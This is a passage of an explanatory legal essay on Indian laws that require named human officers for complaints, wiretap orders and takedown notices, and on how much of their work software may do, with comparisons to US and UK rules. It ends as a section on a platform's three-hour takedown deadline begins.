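# Functions the law reserves for named human officers, and how far they limit automation

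## What it means for a law to require a human officer

Regulators in many countries require a company or a ministry to appoint a named person to a particular post. That person may have to receive orders from the police, settle complaints, approve a wiretap or answer in court when the company breaks the law. Software now does much of the work of these posts. The wording of each requirement determines how much of that work the law still reserves for a person. India's wording for telecommunications and online platforms is unusually detailed.

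Indian law requires a social network to publish the name and contact details of a Grievance Officer, who "shall" acknowledge a complaint within twenty-four hours and resolve it. The duty comes from the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (2021), usually shortened to the IT Rules, issued by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). Software can acknowledge a complaint in a second, but the platform still needs a human officer whose name it can publish.

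### The institutions and the ranks

The IT Rules govern intermediaries, which Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026) defines as individuals or companies that receive, store or transmit electronic records for other people. Social networks, messaging services and internet providers are all intermediaries, though the headline about Meta's advertisements suggests that the definition's limits are open to dispute. A social media intermediary with more than five million registered users in India is a "significant" one and has extra duties, including filling most of the named posts.

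Platforms accept these duties to keep a protection known as safe harbour. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 frees an intermediary from liability for its users' content if it meets certain conditions, including the "due diligence" set out in the IT Rules. A platform that never appoints a grievance officer therefore risks becoming liable for what its users post.

A separate statute, the Telecommunications Act, 2023, covers telephone and network companies, which its rules call telecommunication entities. The Department of Telecommunications' *Telecommunications (Procedures and Safeguards for Lawful Interception of Messages) Rules, 2024* govern wiretaps and replaced provisions dating from 1951. India Code, the government's database of legislation, lists rules under the Act up to July 2026 and shows no later interception rules. Intermediaries must report cyber security incidents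 to the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national agency for such incidents.

Several of these texts specify the rank of the official who may act. A Secretary is the civil servant who heads a ministry or department, so the Union Home Secretary runs the ministry responsible for internal security. Each state government also has Secretaries. A Joint Secretary ranks two grades lower, below an Additional Secretary, and typically runs a division of a ministry. A Director ranks just below a Joint Secretary. An office order from the Ministry of Home Affairs (2025) appointed a Joint Secretary that November who belonged to the 1996 intake of his service, so he had nearly thirty years' experience.

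In the police, a Superintendent usually commands a district. A Deputy Inspector General ranks above that and commonly supervises several districts.

These texts change often. MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026), which took effect on 20 February 2026, cut the time for resolving an ordinary complaint from fifteen days to seven, and the time for obeying a government takedown notice from thirty-six hours to three. Platforms now have two hours to act on complaints about intimate images or impersonation, down from twenty-four. IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI-generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reports that a minister confirmed the three-hour and two-hour limits to parliament in August.

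MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders* (2026), dated 30 March, presents a further draft that would oblige intermediaries to follow the ministry's written advisories and guidelines. Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported on 22 August that the ministry might bring that part into force separately. The draft does not change the named posts.

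### Four kinds of role

It helps to sort the posts by what the law wants from the person in them.

A contact role requires its holder to be reachable and to receive communications. The nodal contact person of a large platform is the clearest case: an employee who coordinates with law enforcement around the clock. ("Nodal", in Indian official English, describes the person or office through which dealings on a subject must pass.)

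The holder of an accountable role must answer for an outcome, whoever or whatever does the work. For example, a large platform's chief compliance officer "shall be responsible for ensuring compliance" with the Act and the rules, but is not expected to check every post personally.

The holder of a deciding role must make the decision in an individual case. The Grievance Appellate Committee, a government-appointed panel that hears appeals from users unhappy with a platform's answer, has this role.

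An officer has an authorising role when an act is lawful only if they approve it first. In India, a wiretap normally needs an order from the Union Home Secretary or the Secretary in charge of a state's home department. Without a valid order, the interception is illegal even if there are good grounds for it.

The grievance officer is hard to classify. The general rule for all intermediaries requires the officer to "acknowledge" and "resolve" complaints, which reads like a deciding role. For large platforms, however, MeitY wrote that the Resident Grievance Officer shall "be responsible for the functions" in the general rule. When a user contests the removal of a post, the same officer need only maintain "appropriate oversight over the mechanism" that settles the dispute. This wording describes an accountable role. On balance, "accountable" seems the better label, at least for large platforms,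 but a court could read the general rule more strictly.

### Four questions to put to any provision

The labels are a shorthand. To classify a new provision one has to go back to its words, and four questions do most of the work:

1. Does it name a post?
2. Does it restrict who may hold the post, for instance to an employee, a resident of India or an official of a certain rank?
3. Does it require the holder to perform an act?
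4. Does it attach liability to the holder personally?

The table applies them to seven posts as the rules stood in December 2026. All seven provisions name a post, which is listed in the first column. The last column covers only liability under the provisions that create the post. Other statutes may punish the same person, for example, for an illegal wiretap.

| Post | Kind of role | Who may hold it | Act the holder must perform | Personal liability |
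|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interception nodal officer | Contact, with a duty to carry out orders | Agency: Superintendent of Police or above. Company: a senior employee, two per service area | Agency: convey the order. Company: acknowledge it within two hours, implement it, report every fortnight | None; the company answers for its staff and vendors |
| Issuer of a takedown notice | Authorising | Joint Secretary or above (a Director where there is none); in the police, Deputy Inspector General or above | Give written reasons, the legal basis and the exact location of the content | None; a Secretary reviews the notices monthly |
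| Nodal contact person | Contact | Employee resident in India, other than the chief compliance officer | Coordinate with law enforcement at all hours | None |
| Grievance officer | Accountable, in places worded as deciding | Large platforms: employee resident in India. Others: no restriction | Acknowledge within 24 hours, resolve within seven days | None |
| Grievance Appellate Committee | Deciding | A chairperson and two whole-time members whom the central government appoints | Decide the appeal, if possible within thirty days | None |
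| CERT-In point of contact | Contact | No condition of rank or residence | Receive CERT-In's requests and directions | None |
| Chief compliance officer | Accountable | Key manager or other senior employee, resident in India | Ensure that the platform observes due diligence | Yes, after a hearing |

The rank requirements all apply to state officials. The requirements for company officers concern employment and residence, and also seniority for the chief compliance officer and the interception nodal officers. Only the chief compliance officer is personally liable under the text that creates the post. That officer also has the vaguest task in the table, because "ensure" describes a result and leaves the method to the company.

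The row for takedown notices covers one of two legal routes. Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) distinguishes notices under section 79, which target unlawful content, from blocking orders under section 69A of the same Act, which the government may issue only on specified grounds. The ranks in the table come from MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), in force since 15 November 2025. The February 2026 amendment added that the issuing officer must be authorised by written order.

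### Holding the post and doing the work

A rule that a person must hold a post does not by itself forbid software from doing the work of the post. Most of the practical questions depend on this distinction, which is easy to miss because conditions on the holder can look like conditions on the work. For example, only a human can meet a requirement that the officer be an employee resident in India, but the requirement does not oblige that person to type the acknowledgement of a complaint, or to read the complaint before the platform's software sorts it.

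The 2024 interception rules do not mention automation. They come closest to reserving the work itself for officers when they require agencies and companies to ensure that any matter relating to an interception order is "handled only by nodal officers". The surrounding provisions concern secrecy and unauthorised interception, so the requirement is most obviously meant to stop other staff from learning whose phone the police are tapping. It is less clear whether "only" also excludes a program that logs or routes the order, and the drafters do not seem to have considered this.

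The IT Rules, by contrast, mention automated tools repeatedly and often require them. Until February 2026, a large platform had to "endeavour to deploy" technology that finds depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, as well as exact copies of content the platform had already removed on official orders. MeitY then deleted "endeavour", so the platform must now deploy such measures. The same amendment requires large platforms to use technical measures to check whether users have truthfully declared that their uploads are synthetic. It also confirms that a platform does not lose safe harbour by removing rule-breaking content that automated tools have detected.

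One provision does require a platform that uses the detection tools just described to arrange "appropriate human oversight" of them, including a periodic review of their accuracy, fairness, bias and effect on privacy. Measured against the four questions, the provision requires an act but does not name a post, set conditions on who does the reviewing or make any individual liable. The rules that create the named posts do not mention machines.

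One can read that silence as permitting automation. MeitY addressed automation in the neighbouring provisions but chose not to restrict how a grievance officer acknowledges or resolves a complaint. The rules also require large platforms to give each complaint a unique ticket number so that the complainant can track it, which suggests that MeitY expected platforms to use software to handle complaints.

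On the stricter reading, an officer who has never seen a complaint has not resolved it, as the words "the Grievance Officer shall" require. The lack of an explicit demand for human work may also be only weak evidence that automation is allowed, since the drafters who created these posts in 2021 may have taken human work for granted.

The permissive reading looks stronger for acknowledgements, forwarding and record-keeping, where the result does not depend on who performs the step. It becomes weaker the more a task involves weighing one person's interests against another's.

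### The reasons for wanting a person

Four reasons usually stand behind these requirements, and they differ in how much they demand of the person.

The most modest purpose of requiring a human officer is to have someone to reach. An agency with an urgent order wants to contact a person directly rather than use a web form or a switchboard in another time zone. This is why a telecommunication entity must send the central government the name, designation, phone number and email address of its nodal officers, and why a large platform's contact must be available day and night.

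Governments and users also want someone they can question. When MeitY confined takedown notices to senior officials in October 2025, it said in *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* that removals would become more transparent, proportionate and accountable. The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that "the accountability of the government increases with this change" and that the orders would come from "a fairly senior level", according to Business Standard's *Govt limits social media notices to joint secys, DIGs* (2025). The argument has some force, because a Joint Secretary who has signed written reasons can be made to defend them before the Secretary who reviews the notices each month. But the signature doesn't guarantee that an officer of that rank has read the notice closely.

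Requiring a named officer also gives the state someone to punish. Many large platforms have their headquarters outside India, where Indian courts cannot easily reach them, but the courts can reach an employee who lives in the country. The residence condition makes most sense as a way to ensure this, since a competent team can do compliance work from anywhere.

The last reason for requiring a human officer is to have someone exercise judgement. The 2024 rules forbid an interception order unless the issuing authority "has considered" that no other reasonable means would obtain the information. The authority must do this before signing, even if no one could later find and punish the signatory.

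If the law requires an officer so that someone can be contacted, questioned and punished, a company or ministry can let software do nearly all the work, provided that a real person is responsible for it and knows enough to answer questions about it. Automation is harder when the law requires an officer's judgement, because the officer must then consider the case. The wording therefore matters most for the Home Secretary, the issuers of takedown notices and the appellate committee. Indian administrative law expects "application of mind" from such officials, meaning that they must actually consider a case before they decide it.

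## Interception orders: who may issue them and who may carry them out

Before the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), India's federal anti-corruption agency, records a businessman's phone calls, at least three officers will normally handle the order under the 2024 interception rules. One signs it, one sends it and one puts it into effect. The rules require judgement only from the officer who signs. The other two mostly pass on or carry out instructions, and software can do much of that.

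### The path of an order

The Union Home Secretary or a state Home Secretary issues interception orders, and the rules call that officer the competent authority. According to a commentary by the law firm Khaitan & Co on Mondaq, the Telecommunications Act permits an order only in a public emergency or in the interest of public safety. The signatory must give reasons and specify the agency and the designation of the officer who will do the intercepting. The Department of Telecommunications allowed orders to cover a "class of persons" or "any particular subject", so one order can cover more than one phone, and a count of orders may understate how many people the agencies overhear.

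In "unavoidable circumstances", which the rules do not define, a Joint Secretary authorised by the Home Secretary may sign instead. In remote areas or for "operational reasons", if neither official can feasibly issue the order, the head or second most senior officer of the agency may do so. In a state, that officer must be at least an Inspector General.

The agency must then send a copy of the order within three working days to the competent authority, which has seven working days from the date of issue to confirm it. If the authority does not confirm the order, the agency must stop intercepting at once and destroy its copies of the intercepted messages within two working days. It may not use those messages for any purpose, including as evidence.

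Seven working days usually span at least nine calendar days, so this exception lets an agency listen for more than a week on its own authority. *Arvind Ravitchandirane vs The Secretary To Government Of India* (Kumar, 2025) describes a bribery case that followed this sequence under the older rules. The CBI ordered seven days of interception on 17 September 2024, and the Home Ministry issued a sixty-day order on 24 September.

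The agency's nodal officer then conveys the signed order in writing or by another secure method that the central government has chosen. If the order is on paper, a police officer of at least Sub-Inspector rank must carry it. The recipient is a nodal officer at the telecom company or at the Department of Telecommunications, which must have two such officers in every service area. The recipient must acknowledge the order within two hours. On the first and sixteenth of each month, the recipient also sends the agency a list of the orders received in the previous fortnight, with their reference numbers and the times of receipt and implementation.

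An order lasts for at most sixty days and can be renewed up to a total of 180. It must reach a review committee within seven working days of being issued or confirmed. The central government's committee consists of the Cabinet Secretary, who is India's most senior civil servant, and the Secretaries for legal affairs and telecommunications. It meets every two months, and can set an order aside and have the intercepted messages destroyed. But if an order is signed just before one meeting, the committee may not review it until the next, by which time it may have expired. The committee can then still have the messages destroyed, but it is too late to stop the interception.

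None of this applies to demonstrations and tests of interception equipment if the department has directed them in writing. Such demonstrations are a routine part of starting a telecom service. According to Khaitan & Co (2026), authorisation rules issued in June 2026 require operators to audit their own interception systems before launch and make them available for demonstration within fifteen days afterwards. An operator that fails to do so may face immediate suspension.

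### How many orders there are, and how much time each one gets

In reply to a right-to-information request, the Ministry of Home Affairs disclosed that the central government alone was issuing 7,500 to 9,000 interception orders a month. The figure dates from 2014. Four years later the Srikrishna Committee, which the government had appointed to propose a data protection law, reported that the review committee faced 15,000 to 18,000 orders at each meeting. That range is exactly two months of orders at the earlier rate, so the two figures are not independent measurements.

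If the committee sat for eight hours without a break, it would have about 1.7 seconds for each order at the midpoint of 16,500 orders, and 1.9 seconds at the lower figure of 15,000. At five minutes per order, reviewing the midpoint figure for two months would take 1,375 hours, or about 172 eight-hour days.

The signatory is supposed to consider each case before the wiretap starts. At the same 8,250 orders a month, a Home Secretary working 22 days would sign 375 a day. In an eight-hour day, that allows about 77 seconds per order, with no time left for running the ministry.

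In the officials' defence, their staff presumably prepare the files, a Joint Secretary may sign some of the orders, and a renewal may need less thought than a first application. The committee might also read a sample closely and pass the rest with little scrutiny. But the rules require it to record findings on whether interception orders comply with the Act, and they do not provide for sampling. When the department consulted on the 2024 rules, PRS Legislative Research, an Indian think tank, warned that such a volume of orders might prevent detailed scrutiny of each case. The final rules kept the committee at three members, meeting every two months.

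All of these figures are old, and no newer official total seems to be public, so the present volume could be much higher or lower. The rules do not require anyone to publish a count, and they limit what an outsider could reconstruct later. Agrawal (2024) reported in Hindustan Times that the Home Secretaries, the agencies and the review committee must destroy their interception records every six months. Records needed for "functional requirements" or under a court's directions are exempt.

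Software could help the committee by checking that every order carries an authorised signature, gives reasons and stays within 180 days, which would leave the members more time for doubtful cases. A program that also decided which cases were doubtful would be harder to justify, because the members would never see the orders it passed.

### What the courts expect of the signatory

The safeguards go back to a case that the People's Union for Civil Liberties (PUCL), an Indian civil liberties group, brought against the government over phone tapping. The Supreme Court decided it in December 1996, although lawyers usually cite it by the 1997 law report. The court held that tapping a phone infringes the constitutional right to life and personal liberty unless it follows a procedure established by law. It directed that normally only a Home Secretary could issue an order and that a committee of officials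 should review it, but it declined to require a judge's approval in advance. The government wrote the court's directions into the telegraph rules in 2007, and the 2024 rules largely keep them.

In PUCL, the court also set a demanding test for the grounds. The Telegraph Act of 1885, then in force, allowed interception only in a public emergency or in the interest of public safety. The court said that either condition "would be apparent to a reasonable person", not secret. One of them must exist before the official considers whether interception is necessary for a purpose such as national security or public order.

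In July 2025 a Madras High Court judge applied that test to a Home Secretary's order in *P.Kishore vs The Secretary To Government* (Venkatesh, 2025). The CBI suspected that P. Kishore, who ran an education company, was bribing a tax official to help the company evade tax. In August 2011 the Home Secretary authorised the CBI to intercept Kishore's calls. In the four-paragraph order, which the judgment reproduces, the Home Secretary declares himself satisfied that interception is necessary "for reasons of public safety", in the interests of public order and to prevent incitement to an offence. He adds that the CBI cannot get the information in any other reasonable way. The order contains no facts about Kishore or the suspected bribe.

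The judge found that the Home Secretary had "mechanically repeated" the words of the statute, and the judge saw no serious application of mind. The judge held that covert surveillance of a suspected bribe could not meet PUCL's test of an apparent danger to the public. When asked about review, the CBI said only that it had received no further direction from the committee, and the judge concluded that the committee had never received the material.

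The government argued that terrorists and organised criminals plan in secret, so a rule that public safety covers only dangers apparent to everyone would exclude some of the gravest threats. The judge answered that only the legislature could widen the power, and noted that Maharashtra had passed a law expressly allowing interception against organised crime. The government's case was also weakened by its own press note of April 2011, in which it had accepted PUCL's reading and said that the law did not permit tapping merely to detect tax evasion.

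According to Verdictum's *Telephone Tapping Constitutes Violation Of Right To Privacy*, the court barred any use of the recordings but allowed the trial court to consider evidence the CBI had gathered independently. The government appealed. In September 2025, Kumar writes, two judges let the trial continue but excluded the intercepted evidence until further orders.

A week before the Kishore ruling, the Delhi High Court had reached the opposite conclusion on similar facts in *Aakash Deep Chouhan versus CBI & Anr* (2025). The case concerned a motorcycle allegedly given as a bribe, which investigators linked to a subcontract for a government exhibition centre. The CBI had intercepted calls on five phone numbers for about seven weeks in 2017 and relied on 74 recorded conversations. The defence complained that officials had issued the orders mechanically. Bar and Bench's *Intercepting phone calls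 to tackle large scale corruption is legal* reports that the judge accepted that corruption on this scale could threaten public safety, given that the main contract was worth about ₹2,150 crore (21.5 billion rupees), but added that not every corruption case would qualify.

The orders in the two cases used much the same wording. The Week's *Delhi HC rejects plea for destroying transcripts of calls texts intercepted* (2025) quotes the Delhi orders as citing "the reason of public safety", along with public order and the prevention of incitement. The Madras court struck down an order partly because of such wording, while the Delhi court let it stand. Until the Supreme Court settles the matter, a Home Secretary cannot know how much individual reasoning an order must contain.

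Courts have begun to decide cases under the new Act. *Telephone Interception Cannot Be Retrospectively Validated By MHA Confirmation Order* (Vaishya, 2026) reports that the Chhattisgarh High Court held that a Home Ministry confirmation cannot retrospectively validate an interception or enlarge its scope. This limits the field exception, because an agency chief who exceeds the power cannot rely on the Home Secretary to correct the mistake afterwards. Bar and Bench's *Phone tapping a severe intrusion on privacy* reports that the same court set aside a CBI order in a corruption case and insisted on strict compliance with the 2023 Act.

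A trial court in Delhi has gone further and expected the signatory to testify. In March 2026 it acquitted a former Home Ministry director of taking a ₹10 lakh (one million rupee) bribe. The case rested mainly on phone calls the CBI had intercepted about sixteen years earlier. SCC Online's *Rouse Avenue Court Acquits Radhey Shyam Sharma in ₹10 Lakh Procurement Bribery* (2026) reports that the prosecution produced the interception orders but never called their author as a witness, and could not show that the review committee had seen them. The judge held that producing an order does not prove it. The case had many other weaknesses, and a trial court's view does not bind other courts. Still, a ministry that wants to use its recordings as evidence would do well to have a signatory who can explain the order under questioning, possibly many years later.

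Under these rulings, a ministry can still use software to draft orders, but letting the software produce them in bulk for signature is risky. At present, a judge can recognise a careless order by its stock template phrases. A language model could write several fluent, specific paragraphs about each suspect, making it harder for a judge to tell whether the Home Secretary had considered the case at all.

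### What the nodal officers can leave to software

Rule 4(4)(a) requires that only nodal officers handle an interception order. The rules also allow electronic transmission, so this requirement cannot be read so literally that it stops an email server from delivering the order. The Khaitan & Co commentary takes the rule to mean that no *other officers* may handle these matters, so that it restricts people but not tools. Another provision makes a company answerable for unauthorised interception by its vendors, which suggests that the drafters expected people other than nodal officers to have some access to the equipment.

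Looking at each of the company's tasks gives a clearer answer than debating the word "handled". A program can acknowledge an order within a second. The fortnightly report is a list of reference numbers and times, which a database will probably compile more accurately than a busy manager. The network's own software already copies the calls. Automatic expiry might even protect the public better than a human officer does, since interception would stop on the sixtieth day even if someone was on leave.

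Staffing also gives companies a reason to automate. The two-hour limit has no exception for nights or weekends, so a company's two nodal officers in a service area would each be on call for 84 hours a week if they split the time equally.

Checking that an order is genuine is harder to automate. Software can compare the signatory's name with a list and confirm that the dates are in order, but it may miss other oddities in a document. In 2005 the telecom company Reliance Infocomm tapped the phone of Amar Singh, a politician, based on a forged order. In 2011 the Supreme Court criticised the company for acting on a paper full of obvious mistakes without checking it with the supposed sender. Having a human officer did not prevent the error in that case, but the court evidently thought a competent one would have called to check.

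The most sensible reading of the rule seems to be that nodal officers must control the system and nobody else may see or operate it. A company could then automate the routine steps and keep an officer to query doubtful orders. But it would have to lock out its ordinary system administrators or appoint them as nodal officers, which the seniority condition makes awkward. No court appears to have ruled on this, and a cautious company would ask the department first.

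### Nationality, residence and the location of the machines

Any requirement that a company's nodal officers be Indian comes from its licence, not from the 2024 rules. The security conditions in the older licences require the officials who deal with lawful interception to be Indian citizens resident in India. This requirement applies to everyone doing the work, so an operator cannot meet it by appointing an Indian manager over a foreign team.

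In June 2026 the government began to replace licences with authorisations under the 2023 Act. JSA's *Telecommunications authorisation regime, 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary of the new rules, lists requirements for Indian management and for security vetting of foreigners in sensitive positions. Existing licences may run to the end of their term, or for five years if they have no fixed term, unless the operator migrates earlier. For some years, therefore, operators may work under different staffing conditions, depending on the licence or authorisation each holds.

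The new rules may constrain software more than staff. JSA notes that they restrict remote access from outside India, and Khaitan & Co point out that operators may not route or share network data abroad, even as a backup copy. An overseas operations centre might therefore be unable to view the data it needs to fix a fault. An operator that wanted to run its interception workflow on a foreign cloud service would probably face these restrictions well before it had to work out what "handled only by nodal officers" means.

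### The Centralised Monitoring System

While lawyers were asking what the company's officer must do personally, the government was building the Centralised Monitoring System to do without that officer. The system connects the agencies to telecom networks through a government-run platform. In Lok Sabha's *CMS to Tap Telephonic Conversations* (2012), a written answer to the lower house of parliament, a minister said that it would allow "electronic provisioning of the targets" across all operators. Provisioning a target means entering a phone number into a network's interception system so that the network starts copying its calls. The government had set aside ₹400 crore (four billion rupees) and expected to finish by August 2014.

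SaveOurPrivacy's *Watch the Watchmen Series Part 2* quotes a more explicit answer from the same minister a year later, in August 2013. The minister said that a government agency would enter the number "without any manual intervention" from the operator. This would make the process quicker and more secret.

The Central Monitoring System (CMS) keeps interception equipment on the carrier's premises but gives control of it to the CMS authority, a body separate from the agencies that request interception. The Department of Telecommunications' *Regarding MPLS connectivity to Central Monitoring System (CMS)* (2014), a letter to long-distance carriers, required them to connect their interception systems to the government's regional monitoring centres through a server on their own sites. An agency with a signed order sends its request to the authority, which enters the target. The carrier's system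 then starts copying, and the intercepted calls go to the agency without the authority being able to see them.

In Lok Sabha's *Centralised Monitoring System* (2015), the telecommunications minister said the system's aim was to "automate the process" of lawful interception. By December 2018, a government report had described the system as "practically complete", according to Centre for Internet and Society's *Big Brother is here*. In a filing cited in Business Standard's *Indian agencies have real-time, remote access to internet traffic*, the internet providers' association told the department that all internet and international long-distance licensees had to connect.

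The 2024 rules don't mention the monitoring system, but they are compatible with it. They let an agency send its order to the Department of Telecommunications' nodal officers instead of the company's, and those officers "receive and act upon" it. Rule 4(4)(a) still requires a human officer, but that officer may work for the government. If the department's officers use the monitoring system, an order can comply with the rule at every step without anyone at the telecom company knowing about it.

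This matters because, at a private operator, the company's officer is the only person in the chain who does not work for the state. The signatory, the agency's nodal officer and all three members of the review committee are government officials, and no judge is involved. The company's officer can ask for a missing order, refuse one with the wrong signature and notice if requests continue after an order has expired. An agency that wanted to listen without an order would therefore have to deceive or recruit someone outside the government. The company also has its own list of the numbers it has tapped, which an investigator could compare with the government's, at least until the company destroys the records two months after an interception stops.

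This check is limited. The order gives the company's officer very little information about the case, so the officer cannot judge whether the grounds are good. The company also depends on the government for its licence. And as Reliance Infocomm showed, an officer may carry out a written request without questioning it. The officer can still catch an interception that has no order behind it, because that only requires noticing that the order is missing.

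The government argues that its system protects people better than the manual process. The department set out its case in internal documents that Philip, D'Monte and Ghosh obtained for the newspaper Mint (*Your Telco Could Help Spy on You*, 2013). Under the manual process, the operator's nodal officer learns whose phone the agency is tapping. The new system prevents this and removes the chance that a company's staff might set up an illegal tap. The agencies cannot enter targets, the authority that enters them cannot listen, and the system keeps a log of commands that nobody can erase. The Home Secretary's order and the review committee remain as before.

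Some of this is persuasive, because fewer people would know the target's identity and a permanent log is better evidence than a manager's memory. But the separation is between two parts of the same government, and a single instruction from above could reach both. The department said that the log "can be examined anytime for misuse", but that does not mean anyone independent will examine it. The lawyer Apar Gupta told Mint that the system had no clear statutory backing, and asked whether every automated tap would still have a reason behind it. Sunil Abraham, then head of the Centre for Internet and Society, wanted a cryptographic audit trail and a new criminal offence for officials of the authority found holding personal information from intercepts.

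Part of the problem has a technical fix, though the 2024 rules don't require it. The system could refuse to enter a number unless the command carried the Home Secretary's digital signature, and it could send a sealed copy of each command to a body outside the executive. That would restore the independent list without telling the company whose phone was involved.

### The American employee and the British adviser

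The United States took the opposite course in 1994. Section 105 of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) requires carriers to ensure that an interception on their switching premises can begin only with lawful authorisation and the "affirmative intervention of an individual officer or employee of the carrier". According to the House of Representatives' report on the bill, the purpose was to deny government agencies the power to activate interceptions remotely inside a carrier's switching premises. A system that let the police enter targets "without any manual intervention" from the carrier, as the Indian minister put it, would be hard to reconcile with section 105.

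Section 105 requires little of the employee's time. The word "intervention" suggests that the employee must act, and a carrier could probably comply by having someone review court orders that software had sorted and checked, and then activate each interception. The employee is also a second outside check on American police, who normally need a judge's order to listen to calls. In India, officials approve the order, so the company's officer would be the first outside check.

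Requiring an employee's approval to activate a lawful tap does not stop an intruder who can reach the equipment or the stored results directly. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers linked to the Chinese state, had broken into several of the country's largest carriers and copied some of the information that police had requested under court orders. India's design carries a related risk because its central platform connects to every operator, so anyone who took it over would gain far more than by breaking into one company.

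In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American carriers, responded to this threat by ruling that section 105 obliges carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception generally. In November 2025, under new leadership, it rescinded the ruling as a misreading of the statute and pointed to security measures that carriers had voluntarily agreed to take. The dispute was about how much network security the section requires, and the rescission did not change the requirement that an employee intervene.

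In Britain, a specialist officer on the requesting side, called the "single point of contact", handles requests for communications data. This means records of who contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content of calls. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the officer advises colleagues who want the data and the people who authorise requests on whether a request is lawful, whether the operator can practically supply the data and what else the request might reveal. The Act normally requires consultation with this officer before an authorisation, with exceptions for cases such as an imminent threat to life. An independent office now authorises most police requests.

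The British contact works for the state and so cannot replace the outsider that India's monitoring system removes. But a trained officer who sees many requests can stop a bad one before it reaches the approver or the company. India's agencies already have nodal officers of at least Superintendent rank, who are senior enough to do the same, but under the 2024 rules their task is only to convey orders that someone else has already signed.

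## Government takedown orders and the platform's contact for police

Fewer people handle a takedown notice than a wiretap order. An official issues the notice, and the platform has three hours to make the post unavailable. The platform's employee is better placed to question the notice than a telecom company's nodal officer is to question a wiretap, because the employee can look at the post and judge whether it breaks the law. But the deadline and the risk of refusing give the employee little opportunity to use that judgment, and at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, software now carries out most of the removals.

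### The two legal routes

Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the central government order a platform or an internet provider to block content, but only on listed grounds, such as the security of the state, public order or friendly relations with foreign countries. A company that disobeys commits an offence. Under the Blocking Rules of 2009, a request goes to a designated officer of at least Joint Secretary rank. That officer chairs a committee drawn from several ministries, which normally gives the author or the platform at least 48 hours to respond. The Secretary of MeitY must then approve the order. In an emergency, the Secretary can order the block first, and the committee considers the block within 48 hours. The committee of Secretaries that reviews wiretaps also reviews blocking orders after they are issued.

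Section 79(3)(b) withdraws safe harbour from a platform that fails to remove unlawful material "expeditiously" after the government has notified it, but it gives no express power to issue orders. A notice can cover anything that any law prohibits. State governments and their police can send notices themselves, whereas under section 69A they have to ask the central government. Nishith Desai Associates, an Indian law firm, found that officials had often used section 79 to demand removals on vague grounds, which created a parallel system that could bypass the safeguards of section 69A.

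In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld section 69A, citing the safeguards in the Blocking Rules. It narrowed section 79(3)(b) so that a platform has to act only if it receives a court order or a government notification, and can ignore a private demand without losing its protection. The Court did not settle who in government may send a notification or what procedure they must follow.

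Suppose a police inspector in Lucknow finds a video on Facebook that seems to incite violence. Under the current rules, the inspector can't write to Facebook directly and must persuade a state-authorised Deputy Inspector General to send a notice. The notice cites the law, describes the unlawful act and gives the video's exact address. It will probably travel through Sahyog, a Home Ministry portal. Facebook's contact for law enforcement receives it, and Facebook blocks the video in India within three hours. A Secretary in the state government reviews the notice within the following month, and nobody has to hear from the person who posted the video at any stage.

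### Who may sign a notice

Until November 2025, rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, which governs these notices, set no minimum rank for the sender. Platforms complained of vague demands from officials whose authority they could not confirm. One of them, X (formerly Twitter), challenged the system in the Karnataka High Court. When X lost in September 2025, it warned that millions of police officers would be able to issue takedown orders.

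About four weeks after winning that case, the government narrowed the rule anyway. The text MeitY published on 22 October 2025 introduced the current minimum ranks, normally Joint Secretary for ministries and state departments and Deputy Inspector General for the police. It also added a duty to give written reasons and the exact address of each item. In the monthly review, a Secretary must check that the notices are necessary, proportionate and consistent with section 79.

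In its press release, MeitY attributed the change to an internal review that found a need for senior-level accountability, precise identification of content and regular higher-level checks. Nishith Desai Associates saw it as a response to the platforms' complaints. The two explanations are compatible, because a platform can obey or contest a notice about one web address much more easily than a demand to remove everything on a subject.

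The government authorises a post, and whoever holds that post may sign. In a May 2026 notification, for example, the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) authorised its "Joint Secretary (Films)" to send notices. The February 2026 amendment in the Gazette of India (2026) clarified that a police force may have "one or more" authorised officers. A state that wants to send more notices can therefore authorise more people, as long as each holds the required rank.

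The October text lets the senior officer act "through a single corresponding officer" in an authorised agency, a phrase that is harder to interpret. If the corresponding officer only transmits the notice, this is a contact role, and software could do most of the work. But the Joint Secretary's rank protects users much less than it appears to if the corresponding officer also chooses which posts to take down and writes the reasons.

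A court has already rejected a takedown notice from an officer who was too junior to issue it. According to Bar and Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order*, the Superintendent of Police in Yamuna Nagar, a district of Haryana, had Facebook block the page of a news company, Haryana 24 News Network. The police said that one of the company's directors was accused of extortion and was using the page to intimidate the victim. On 5 October 2026 the Punjab and Haryana High Court set the notice aside because a Superintendent ranks below a Deputy Inspector General. The state argued that it had delegated the power, but could not cite a provision that allowed this. The judge called the notice "sheer highhandedness", even though the allegation behind it was serious.

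Other notices may have the same defect. In The News Minute's *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, freelance journalist Sachin Gupta says X sent him two police notices about his posts, both from officers of inspector rank. He says senior officers in the two districts knew nothing about the notices when he contacted them. This is one man's account. The sender's rank is about the easiest thing in a notice to check, and a simple program could reject any notice whose signatory is not on a list of authorised officers.

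The monthly review is a weaker safeguard. Nishith Desai Associates noted that the amendment does not specify how the Secretary should conduct it, or whether an adverse finding cancels the notice. Even if such a finding does cancel the notice, a post about a current protest may be of little interest by the time it reappears.

### What the platform's contact does in three hours

A large platform's nodal contact person must be reachable at all hours and ensure compliance with lawful orders. In practice, someone or something has to receive each notice, authenticate it, assess it, act on it and keep a record, although MeitY did not divide the job into these steps. The February 2026 amendment cut the time allowed for removal from thirty-six hours to three.

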